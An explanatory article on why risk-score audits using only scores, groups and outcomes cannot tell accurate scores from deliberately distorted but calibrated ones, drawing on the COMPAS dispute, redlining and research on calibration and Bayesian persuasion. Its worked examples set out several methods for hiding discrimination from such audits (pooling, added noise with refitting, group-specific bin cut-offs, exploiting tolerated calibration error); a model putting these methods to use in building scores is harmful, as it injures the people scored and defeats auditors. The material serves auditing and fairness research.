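# Why scores and outcomes alone cannot show whether a risk score is accurate or deliberately distorted

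## What does an auditor of a risk score see, and what stays hidden?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, default on a loan or fall ill. Courts, banks and hospitals use such scores to help decide whom to detain, lend to or treat. Journalists and researchers audit the scores, often to find out whether they treat one group of people worse than another. These auditors are usually outsiders who have the scores, each person's group and a record of what happened afterwards, but they often cannot see how the scores were produced.

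Much of the research concerns pretrial detention in the United States, where a judge decides after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for the case to end. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by a company then named Northpointe. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), a methods note from the investigative news organisation ProPublica, explains that software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, one of them for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

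### Scores, outcomes and true risk

The features X are the recorded facts about a person from which someone could compute a score, such as age, prior arrests and answers to a questionnaire. The group A is the category whose treatment the auditor cares about, such as race or sex, and it may or may not be among the features. The outcome Y is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not. In the Broward data, Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years. The literature loosely calls this reoffending, although people can reoffend without being arrested, or be arrested without reoffending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that police often arrest white and Black people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. A score that predicts arrests well will reflect that difference.

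The score S should approximate the true risk, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the share of people with recorded features x who go on to have the outcome. True risk depends on which features are recorded. Suppose a county records only age, and half of its defendants under 25 reoffend. Then every defendant under 25 has a true risk of 50%. If the county starts to record prior arrests as well, the same young people may divide into some with a risk of 30% and some with a risk of 70%, even though their behavior hasn't changed. In the model used in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), people with identical features may go on to do different things, but no procedure that works from the features can tell them apart.

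An accurate score is therefore close to r(x) for each set of features. Being right on average is a much weaker property. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a model that ignores the features and assigns every member of a group the group's base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in that group. Its scores match the average outcome in every group but don't distinguish between members of the same group.

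Courts and lenders act on scores by setting a decision threshold t and detaining or refusing anyone who scores at or above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the threshold for pretrial detention. In their analysis, detention is justified when the true risk is at least the harm of detaining a person divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%. The argument assumes that the score S equals the true risk r(x), and errors in the score do damage when they move someone across the threshold.

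Once a threshold is set, an auditor can count mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who score at or above the threshold. The true positive rate is the same share among people with the outcome, and the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random person who had the outcome has a higher score than a random person who did not, so a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC depends only on how a score ranks people, so rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves it unchanged.

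The most important test for what follows is calibration within groups, which holds when, in each group, people scored s have the outcome with frequency s: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so studies of COMPAS check a looser version, in which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that 1 − r(x) passes the looser version, although it ranks everybody backwards. The strict version rules out that score, but the base-rate score of Petersen and colleagues satisfies it exactly.

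### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* made COMPAS famous by charging that it was biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the county sheriff through a public records request, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Their central comparison covered 7,214 people and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had such a score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23% (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

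Northpointe answered that the auditors had looked at the wrong quantity. Its own test was predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people above the threshold reoffend in each group, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In ProPublica's tables that share was 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were not arguing on the company's behalf, responded separately in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They examined calibration by comparing reoffending at each level of the score. Among low-risk defendants, 29% of white and 35% of Black people reoffended; the figures were 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high category. They also objected that Northpointe had developed its reoffending scales for people under supervision after a conviction, and that ProPublica had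 combined medium and high scores.

In a 2016 newspaper article, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reported that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the Black defendants reoffended. A judge can therefore take a seven to mean about the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

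Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped recently screened people who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% under a consistent cut-off date. Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, because they count only people who did not reoffend, and it barely changes the false negative rates, so ProPublica's finding still holds. The 60% and 61% are probably both too high, because they come from the same data.

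### Why each side could be right

Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova shows this with the equation FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR), where p is a group's base rate, PPV is the share of people above the threshold who have the outcome, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rates in Chouldechova's sample were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rates would have to be 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a version without a threshold. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score calibrated within groups cannot give both groups the same average score among people with the outcome and also the same average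 among people without it. This theorem rules out less than is often assumed. As Petersen and colleagues note, a calibrated score can have the same AUC in both groups, and the yes-or-no decisions based on it can even have equal error rates. With unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, however, a calibrated score cannot satisfy the stricter condition they call separation, which requires the score to be independent of group among people with the same outcome and would make error rates equal at every threshold.

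A gap in error rates between groups is weak evidence of bad design, because a good-faith attempt at accuracy can also produce one. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) fitted their own model to the records of 3,377 Broward defendants, predicting violent crime without using race. They applied a single risk threshold that would have detained 30% of all defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The gap can arise even when base rates are equal. The same paper simulates two populations with the same average risk, and the one with more high-risk people has the higher false positive rate.

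### What calibration leaves open

Unequal error rates do not prove that a score was deliberately distorted, and the 2017 paper argues that calibration does not rule distortion out. According to the paper, nobody can determine from scores and outcomes alone whether the scores are accurate estimates of true risk or were designed to produce racial disparities.

Outcome data record each person's score, group and outcome, so they show an auditor only how often each combination of the three occurs. A calibration check compares each score with the average outcome among people in the same group who received that score. True risk always passes this check because it is defined as the frequency of the outcome among people with the same features. Many other scores also pass, including scores whose maker discarded information about one group so that its members would fall on the side of the threshold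 the maker wanted. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare each person's score S with their true risk r(x), but outcome data do not include the features x.

A risk score is distorted if its maker dropped, blurred or pooled information in order to change how a group is treated. The same loss of information can also be an innocent error, caused by missing data, oversight or a fault. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that they had no evidence of any organisation deliberately ignoring relevant information when it built a risk score, but that negligence could have similar effects. Their own model predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. This gap is little evidence of distortion, because COMPAS scores come in ten coarse steps and Northpointe had not trained them specifically for Broward County, and either fact might account for a difference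 of this size.

Outcome data can still show that a score overstates a group's risk, as COMPAS does for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored seven reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men who scored five, while men who scored seven reoffended more than 60% of the time. An auditor can detect this overstatement from scores, sex and outcomes alone, but those data do not show why it occurs. The explanation came from ProPublica, which reported that Northpointe sold a separate version for women and that Broward County did not use it.

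For race, where the scores came close to passing, auditors in 2016 had little to go on beyond scores and outcomes. Their files also included age, sex, charges and prior offences, but COMPAS draws on 137 questions, and the company kept its calculations secret as proprietary. It gave ProPublica only the basics of the formula, which included education and employment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concluded in 2016 that COMPAS might still be biased and that outsiders could not tell. A year later they advised auditors to inspect the algorithm itself as well as the decisions it leads to. The kind of inspection possible depends on what the maker hands over.

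| What the auditor may hold | What it consists of | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | Score, group and later outcome for each person (S, A, Y) | Check calibration within groups, error rates at any threshold, and AUC |
| Features | The recorded facts X about each person, joined to the outcome data | Estimate true risk from those facts and compare it with the score |
| Query access | Permission to submit chosen inputs to the model and read its scores | Change one input at a time and watch the score |
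| Code | The scoring program, with its weights and cut-offs | Read which features enter the score and how |
| Procedure | The choice of target, candidate features, exclusions, training and binning, with the reasons recorded | Trace what the maker left out or merged, and the reasons given at the time |

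## How can a score match the outcomes and still be distorted?

The maker of a risk score can distort it without breaking calibration by giving people of different risk the same score, provided that score is their average risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant, including the high-risk ones, and to have a defense against accusations of discrimination. The official therefore applies the same rule to everyone and detains anyone who scores 30% or more.

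### The pretrial example

The official uses individual records, including prior arrests, to sort Black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%. Overall, 20% of Black defendants reoffend. White defendants also reoffend at an overall rate of 20%, but the official ignores their records and gives them all a score of 20%.

The paper gives no headcounts, so suppose that each group has 1,000 defendants. Suppose also that in both groups a full use of the records would put 400 people at 10%, 400 at 20% and 200 at 40%. "Reoffend" here means "would reoffend if released", so that people in detention have an outcome too. An auditor with outcome data would see this:

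| Group | Score | Defendants | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 | Release |
| Black | 20% | 400 | 80 | 320 | Release |
| Black | 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | Detain |
| White | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | Release |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. Among Black defendants, the predicted outcome occurs for 40 of the 400 scored at 10%, 80 of the 400 scored at 20%, and 80 of the 200 scored at 40%. Among white defendants, all 1,000 are scored at 20%, and the outcome occurs for 200. Yet the court detains the 200 Black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants, although 200 of the white defendants also have a true risk of 40%.

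Other measures do differ between the groups. The court detains 120 of the 800 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 15%, and 80 of the 200 who would, a true positive rate of 40%. Both rates are zero for white defendants. A random Black reoffender has a higher score than a random Black non-reoffender 52% of the time and the same score 31% of the time. The AUC counts ties as half, so it is 0.52 + 0.155 = 0.675 for Black defendants. It is 0.5 for white defendants, who all have the same score.

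An auditor would notice these gaps and could tell from the AUC that the scores do not distinguish one white defendant from another, but neither finding would establish the cause.

### The same data without any distortion

Another county might have the same recorded features for every white defendant, perhaps because most of them came from a neighbouring state that doesn't share its arrest records. Each white defendant then has the same true risk r(x), 20%. The county's analyst uses everything on file for both groups, and nobody could compute a better score from that file.

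In the county with missing records, the score equals r(x) for all 2,000 people. In the official's county, it is wrong for 600 white defendants, 400 with a true risk of 10% and 200 with a true risk of 40%. But the table of outcome data is identical in both counties, so anything an auditor could calculate from it is also the same, including the false positive rates of 15% and 0 and the AUCs of 0.675 and 0.5. An auditor therefore can't use the table to flag the official without also flagging the blameless analyst.

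Some cases fall in between: somebody recorded the information, but the score's maker didn't use it, sometimes with good intentions. For example, a maker may drop housing stability to be fair if it predicts reoffending less well for minorities than for white people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this practice common and perhaps reasonable, but warn that discarding the information may do the same damage as a deliberate scheme.

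Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) observe in *Designing equitable algorithms* that the available features sometimes predict less well for some groups, and the remedy may be to collect more features. More generally, Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) write in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* that if one group's scores are much less spread out than another's, either its members are harder to predict or more information about them was lost in producing the scores. They write that determining which is true can be "challenging, if not impossible". An auditor with the features could distinguish the official from the analyst with missing records, but would need evidence of intent to distinguish the official from a careless designer.

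### Scoring by zip code

The official's trick works because, among people in a group who have the same score, the fraction who reoffend is the average of their true risks. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the average of r(x) over the people in group a with score s, provided r(x) takes account of group. The maker of a score can therefore give people of any risk the same score, and it stays calibrated if it equals their average risk.

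A bank can do the mixing with only an applicant's address. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and estimates the risk of default from zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. The scheme works only if Black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates and Black applicants tend to live where default is more common.

As a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two zip codes, Northside and Southside, and refuses anyone with a risk of 15% or more.

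- Northside has 800 Black and 200 white applicants. In each group, half have a true risk of 5% and half have a true risk of 35%, so the average is 20%.
- Southside has 200 Black and 800 white applicants. In each group, 90% have a true risk of 5% and 10% have a true risk of 35%, so the average is 8%.

When the bank scores applicants by zip code, everyone in Northside gets 20% and everyone in Southside gets 8%. It turns away 800 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of the 1,000 white ones. Had it used individual records, it would have refused 420 Black applicants and 180 white ones. Scoring by zip code hurts the 400 Black and 100 white applicants in Northside whose true risk is 5%. The score is still calibrated, because Black and white applicants in each zip code default at exactly the predicted rate.

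This scheme is easier to expose than the official's, because the same score has to be accurate for two groups. If Black applicants in Northside defaulted less often than their white neighbours, the score would overstate the Black applicants' risk, and an auditor with complete outcomes could detect this. But real lenders rarely have complete outcomes, because they can't observe whether people who never received a loan would have defaulted.

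Zip-code scoring is a simplified analogue of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to well-qualified minority applicants on the basis of coarse information, usually their neighbourhood. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racially motivated redlining. The Federal Reserve Board defines redlining as giving people unequal access to credit, or unequal terms, because of race or another prohibited characteristic, according to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining*. A zip-code score fits that definition only if race was the reason for it, which outcome data cannot show.

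### Pairing low-risk with high-risk people

Zip codes mix people who happen to live near each other. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the more general point that a maker can alter a group's scores directly by combining low-risk with high-risk members and giving them all their average. The official's score for white defendants is an extreme case. The 200 people at 40% and the 400 at 10% average 20%, so they can all receive the same 20% score that the remaining 400 already have.

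A more careful official could change fewer scores. Suppose the official combines the 200 white defendants at 40% with only 200 of those at 10%, and gives all 400 a score of 25%. White scores now take three values, 10%, 20% and 25%, and all three are calibrated. The AUC for white defendants rises from 0.5 to about 0.59, which halves the gap with Black defendants, but the court still detains no white defendants. The 200 Black defendants at 40% are harmed exactly as much as before, because they remain in jail while equally risky white defendants go free. The distortion is harder to notice than it would be with 1,000 identical scores, because these scores look like they came from a slightly weak model.

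### Adding noise and refitting

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe another method, in which the maker adds random noise to the true risks of the favoured group. The maker then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict reoffending from the noisy values, and uses its predictions as the new scores. This method doesn't require the maker to choose whom to combine.

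Noise alone would break calibration. Many people have a high noisy value only by chance, so people with high values reoffend less often than predicted. The refit restores calibration by replacing each noisy value with an estimate of how often people with that value reoffend. Because the noise has removed information, the new scores cluster around the group's average. In the paper's simulation, nobody in the favoured group stays above the threshold.

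In a cruder version, the official keeps each of the 1,000 white defendants' true risk levels with a probability of 40%, and otherwise swaps in the level of a random white defendant. Of the people now listed at 40%, a fraction of 0.4 belong there, and the other 0.6 have an average risk of 20%, the same as the whole group. Together they reoffend at a rate of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%, so refitting gives them a score of 28%, just under the threshold. People listed at 10% get 16%, and people listed at 20% stay at 20%. All three scores are calibrated, and the court releases all the white defendants. The losers are again the Black defendants at 40%, whose records the official left intact.

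Bad record-keeping could produce the same scores. According to the paper, the bunched distribution is a perfectly plausible one for risk, and without further information nobody can tell whether the inputs were already noisy or the maker added the noise.

Researchers have studied blurring as a way to make scores fairer. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) wanted to equalise one kind of error between two groups while keeping both groups' scores calibrated. Their algorithm takes the group with the lower error and replaces the scores of a random share of its members with the group's average. The scores stay calibrated because people chosen at random have the outcome at the group's average rate, and everyone else's scores were already calibrated.

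The authors prove that no calibrated method can equalise the errors while making fewer errors than theirs. But they object to their own method because it makes the score worse for one group and chooses at random whose information to withhold. They could not equalise false positives in COMPAS scores, because even giving every white defendant the group average would not have closed the gap. If an auditor finds that one group's scores are blurred, the cause may therefore be an attempt at fairness.

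### Binning with different cut-offs

Many tools report a category such as low, medium or high instead of a probability. Auditors then usually apply the looser version of calibration, with equal reoffending rates in each category. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a maker can pass this check while using different cut-offs for different groups. They draw the example as a pair of curves for a red group and a blue group. The same thing happens with 600 invented defendants in each:

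| Category | Red group | Blue group | Reoffending rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 people at 5% | 200 people at 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 200 people at 20% | 100 at 10% and 100 at 30% | 20% |
| High | 100 at 30% and 100 at 70% | 200 people at 50% | 50% |

A court that detains everyone in the high category will detain red defendants with a true risk of 30% and release blue defendants with the same risk. The red group is worse off because it faces a lower cut-off. The score is still calibrated because the rate in a category is an average over everyone in it, and the red defendants at 70% raise the average of the high category enough to offset those at 30%.

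Unlike the official's scheme, this one creates no difference between the groups that an auditor could notice. Each category has 200 people from each group, and within each category the groups reoffend at the same rate, so their false positive rates, true positive rates and AUCs are equal.

An honest maker could also fail the check. Suppose the high category began at 30% for everyone. The red group's high category would stay the same, with half its members reoffending, but the blue group's would gain 100 people with a 30% risk, which would lower its reoffending rate to 43%. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that honest binning will typically break calibration when there are only a few categories and the groups' risks are distributed differently. The similar reoffending rates that Flores and colleagues found in the three COMPAS categories are therefore only weak evidence that the same cut-offs applied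 to both races, and they aren't evidence of different cut-offs either.

### Which side of the threshold the average lies on

Blurring pulls scores towards a group's average, so its effect depends on whether that average is above or below the threshold. The white defendants' average is 20%, below the threshold of 30%, so blurring spares the 200 with a true risk of 40% from detention. If the threshold were 15%, the same blurred scores would lead the court to detain all 1,000 white defendants, including 400 with a true risk of 10%. Accurate scores would have led it to detain 600.

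Northside's applicants are in that second position, because their average is 20% and the threshold is 15%. This is why the two schemes seem to work in opposite directions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that redlining ignores information about the disfavoured group, while the official ignores information about the favoured one. A maker who wants to help or harm a group by blurring its scores therefore needs to know roughly what threshold the court or bank will use.

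Corbett-Davies and Goel tested blurring on their own estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County. They merged larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, gave everyone in a set its average risk, and kept the detention threshold at 25%. About 21% of Black defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so the average was below the threshold and blurring moved people out of detention. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell until it equalled the rate for white defendants. By then the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

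An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would have thought this ruined score was an improvement. Fewer Black defendants would have stayed in jail, but those released would not have been chosen for being the safest. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe those still detained as simply unlucky, since they were no longer the riskiest.

Changing the threshold afterwards can't correct the distortion. Garg and colleagues imagine a lender that requires at least a 70% chance of repayment. It has perfect predictions for one group and a score of 50% for every member of the other. The lender accepts everyone in the first group who will repay and nobody in the second, where half would have repaid. If it lowers the threshold for the second group, it still can't identify the half who will repay. A judge using the official's scores has the same problem, because whatever threshold the judge sets for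 white defendants, the judge will detain either all 1,000 or none.

### What blurring costs, and why the cost is hidden

Blurring can also make the decision-maker's own results worse. Garg and colleagues compare a calibrated score with a refinement of it, which is a second calibrated score that can give different values to people who shared one, while keeping their average the same. They prove that if the decision-maker selects the same share of people with each score, the refinement has a true positive rate at least as high and a false positive rate no higher.

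Suppose the court has to detain 200 of the 1,000 white defendants. If it knew their true risks, it would choose the 200 whose risk is 40%, of whom 80 would reoffend. If their scores are identical, it has to choose at random and can expect only 40 of the 200 to reoffend. The true positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, and the false positive rate rises from 15% to 20%.

The official detains no white defendants, so the loss in this group comes from releases instead. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a formula in which detaining a person with true risk r produces a net benefit of r − c, where c is the number of prevented crimes needed to offset one detention. A threshold of 30% corresponds to c = 0.3. Detaining the 200 white defendants at 40% would prevent 80 of them from reoffending, and 60 prevented crimes would be enough to offset the detentions. By releasing them, the official gives up a net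 benefit equivalent to preventing 20 crimes.

The bank likewise gives up profit when it turns away creditworthy people in Northside. Economists call sacrificing profit to avoid dealing with a group taste-based discrimination, and Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the term to their imagined bank.

Measuring such a sacrifice would help auditors expose a distorted score, but they can't measure it from outcome data, which show only that 1,000 white defendants have a score of 20% and reoffend at a rate of 20%. By those figures, detaining any of them has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so releasing them all looks like the best decision. In the county with missing records, releasing them all is the best decision anyone could make from the file.

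Garg and colleagues define the information content of a calibrated score s as 1 minus four times the average of s(1 − s). It is 1 if every score is a correct 0 or 1, and 0 if every score is 50%. An auditor can compute it from the scores. In the pretrial example, it is 0.408 for Black defendants and 0.36 for white defendants.

Information loss measures how much a maker has blurred the true risks. It is four times the average squared difference between true risk and score. For the official's white defendants it is 4 × (0.4 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.2²) = 0.048. Garg and colleagues prove that the loss always equals the information content of the true risks minus that of the score, which here is 0.408 − 0.36 = 0.048. In the county with missing records, the true risks are all 20%, so their information content is also 0.36 and the loss is zero.

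The auditor has the 0.36 in both counties but also needs the information content of the white defendants' true risks, which depends on the features. Garg and colleagues allow one shortcut: if the auditor has reason to believe that true risks are similarly distributed in both groups, the auditor can infer the difference in loss from the difference in information content between the groups' scores. That belief would be correct in the official's county and wrong in the county with missing records, but the outcome data are the same in both.

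## How much distortion can outcome data hide?

The official's scores and the scores from the county with missing records produced the same table of outcome data. This can happen with any score that is calibrated within groups, not only with the numbers in that example, because there is always a possible county in which the same score is accurate for everyone and the outcome data are the same.

### The proof

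If a score S is calibrated within groups, then P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, however its maker produced it. A second county could have the same people and outcomes but record only the number S and the group A for each person. The features there are x = (s, a), so the true risk is r(s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s. An analyst in that county who publishes S is publishing everyone's true risk. Both counties have the same number of people with each combination of score, group and outcome, so their outcome data are identical.

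Collecting more outcome data doesn't help an auditor tell the two counties apart. Random samples from the two counties follow the same distribution, so a test that flags the distorted score 80% of the time also flags the blameless analyst's score 80% of the time. The data therefore don't change the odds the auditor gave to the two explanations beforehand.

The proof also covers scores that are not probabilities, such as the COMPAS scale from 1 to 10. If such a scale passes the looser version of calibration and people with higher scores reoffend at higher rates, it would rank everybody exactly by true risk in a county that recorded only score and group.

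Real counties record more than a score and a group, and another version of the argument keeps all the features. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) keep each person's features and score but imagine redrawing the outcomes, so that a person with score s has the outcome with probability s. They prove that the real and redrawn data have the same joint distribution of score and outcome if and only if the score is perfectly calibrated.

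Applying this result to each group separately gives another innocent explanation of the official's table. Perhaps the white defendants have full records, but prior arrests happen not to predict whether they reoffend, so the reoffending rate is 20% both for those with long records and for those with none. An auditor would find that hard to believe because of what they know about arrests and reoffending in general, which is not in the outcome data.

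Real scores are only roughly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu measure the shortfall with the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between a score and the frequency of the outcome among people with that score. They show that this error equals the largest difference between any event's probability in the real data and its probability in the redrawn data. If the error is two percentage points, no event involving a single person's score and outcome can differ in probability by more than two points between the two datasets. With data on many people, an auditor can detect such an error, but this only shows that the score is miscalibrated, which can also have innocent causes.

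### The scores a maker can choose from

The proof shows that outcome data can hide distortion, but not how much. To measure that, suppose the maker knows everyone's true risk and wants the score to stay calibrated. Pooling people within a group, as the official did, produces a mean-preserving contraction of the true risks, in which the average stays the same and the values move closer together.

Let λᵢ be the share of the group with true risk pᵢ, and let Gᵢⱼ be the fraction of those people who get score fⱼ from the maker. The share of the group with score fⱼ is then νⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢGᵢⱼ, and calibration requires νⱼfⱼ = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢGᵢⱼ. For the more careful official's pool of 400 white defendants, νⱼ = 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and fⱼ = (0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) / 0.4 = 25%.

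Every mean-preserving contraction gives a calibrated score, and every calibrated score is a mean-preserving contraction, because the people who share a score of s must have an average true risk of s and so form such a pool. A calibrated score therefore cannot go above the highest true risk in the group or below the lowest, so none of the official's white defendants could receive 50% or 5%.

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, prove the corresponding result for forecasts made one after another. In their example, tomorrow's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as today's. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, it rains on four of the five days forecast at 80% and one of the five forecast at 20%. Another forecaster blurs these forecasts into 60% and 40%, and it rains on three of the five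 days forecast at 60% and two of the five forecast at 40%. Both forecasters pass because the frequency of rain matches their forecasts. A third forecaster who exaggerates to 100% and 0% fails, because it stays dry on one of the days forecast at 100%.

The second forecaster could keep this up in the long run if two thirds of the days with a 60% forecast have a true chance of 80% and the other third have a true chance of 20%. The average true chance on those days is (2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 20% = 60%.

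### The link to Bayesian persuasion

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of a sender who chooses what to reveal in order to influence a receiver's decision. The sender commits in advance to a rule for turning private information into messages. The receiver knows the rule, works out what each message implies, and takes the action that is best for the receiver. The sender can't lie about the rule but can choose how much it reveals.

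In Jain and Perchet's model the forecaster makes no such commitment, and the receiver knows neither the forecaster's strategy nor the process that generates the weather. The receiver only compares past forecasts with what happened, and trusts the forecasts as long as they pass this test. Jain and Perchet prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do exactly as well, in the long run, as the sender in the persuasion model. The result assumes that the process is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical pattern doesn't change over time and that long-run frequencies converge. It also assumes that the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter the forecaster from failing on purpose.

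*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for a single population, which is closer to a risk score. A perfectly calibrated predictor can have a given distribution of predictions exactly when a sender can induce the same distribution of beliefs in a receiver. In the pretrial example, the sender is the official and the receiver is a court that detains anyone at 30% or more. The question is how far the official can change the number of detentions.

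A forecaster can have a commercial motive for distortion, without hostility to anyone. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that gains reputation from precise forecasts but keeps users on its site longer with vague ones. The true chance that the market is in its high state is always 5% or 95%. For some weightings of the two goals, the platform does best by announcing 15% or 85%. It announces 15% on eight ninths of the days when the true chance is 5% and on one ninth of the days when it is 95%. The true chance on the days it announces 15% therefore averages 15%, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the platform's record.

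### Bounds for the 1,000 defendants

Of the official's 1,000 white defendants, 400 have a true risk of 10%, 400 have a true risk of 20%, and 200 have a true risk of 40%. The court would detain 200 of them if it saw truthful scores, but it detains none when it sees the official's scores, which are also calibrated.

A calibrated score can also raise the number of people detained to 400. The people detained must have an average true risk of at least 30%, so the number is largest when the riskiest are detained first. The 200 people at 40% and 200 of those at 20% average exactly 30%, and adding anyone else would bring the average below the threshold. An official who wanted to harm this group could therefore score those 400 people at 30% and leave the other scores unchanged. Half of the people detained would then have a true risk of 20%. A single score for the whole group could only have kept it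 out of detention, so pooling selected people gives the score's maker more freedom than pooling everyone.

The same reasoning gives the range for any threshold:

| Threshold | Detained with truthful scores | Fewest with a calibrated score | Most with a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 600 | 201 | 1,000 |
| 25% | 200 | 0 | 666 |
| 30% | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

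These bounds apply when the true risks are known. An auditor instead starts from the scores and has to work out what the true risks could be. Suppose all 1,000 people in a group have a calibrated score of 20%. If a fraction q of them have a true risk of 30% or more, those people alone contribute at least 0.3q to the average, so 0.3q can't exceed 0.2 and q can't exceed two thirds. It reaches two thirds when that share of the group has a risk of exactly 30% and the rest have no risk. At the other extreme, everyone's risk is 20%. The auditor knows only that between 0 and 666 people belong above the threshold.

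The official left the Black defendants' scores intact, but they are not much easier to verify. Of the 400 scored at 10%, up to a third could have a true risk of 30% or more, and of the 400 scored at 20%, up to two thirds could. Of the 200 scored at 40%, anywhere from 29 to 200 could, because a few people certain to reoffend could raise the average of many just below the threshold. The total for the group could be anywhere from 29 to 599, although it is actually 200.

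The range of possible losses is similarly wide under the information measure from Garg and colleagues. Information content cannot exceed 1, and the white defendants' scores have an information content of 0.36, so the loss could be between 0 and 0.64. The official's scheme lost 0.048, but the same outcome data are also consistent with a loss about thirteen times as large.

### Tolerating some calibration error

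Auditors rarely insist on perfect calibration, and a maker can exploit whatever error they allow. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a maker whose predictor may have an expected calibration error of up to ε, while the person using the predictions takes them at face value. For a choice between two actions, the paper derives the maker's best predictor explicitly. The predictor starts with the people at highest true risk and works down the ranking, giving each a score exactly at the threshold until the error reaches ε. Everyone else gets an accurate score.

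Among the 1,000 defendants, even a small allowance for error permits many more detentions. With no allowance, at most 400 people can be detained, as before. An allowance of one percentage point raises the maximum to 500. The maker gives a score of 30% to the 200 people at 40% and to 300 of those at 20%. Together, these 500 people reoffend at a rate of 28%, so the score is off by two points for half of the defendants, or one point on average. An allowance of two points is enough to detain 600 people, five points 750, and ten points all 1,000.

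Differences of a few points are common. Flores and colleagues found gaps of up to six points between Black and white defendants in the same COMPAS category. Because the categories make no numerical prediction, these gaps are not strictly calibration errors, but they indicate how precise auditors can be.

Feng and Tang also show that when the maker's payoff depends only on the prediction, at least one of the predictors that are best for the maker errs only at the two ends of the scale, where low predictions are too low and high ones too high. An auditor who found this pattern would have little reason to suspect a scheme, because neural networks often show it after ordinary training. A larger error allowance doesn't always hurt the person who relies on the predictions. Feng and Tang construct a case in which both that person and the maker gain, because a maker with some room for error prefers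 to reveal more.

Tang and colleagues study another relaxed test, decision calibration, which requires only that the average score match the outcome rate among all the people who receive the same decision. A maker could randomly give half of the 200 defendants whose risk is 40% a score of 30% and the other half a score of 50%. Both scores are wrong by ten percentage points, but the court detains all 200 and their average score is still 40%, so the test detects no error.

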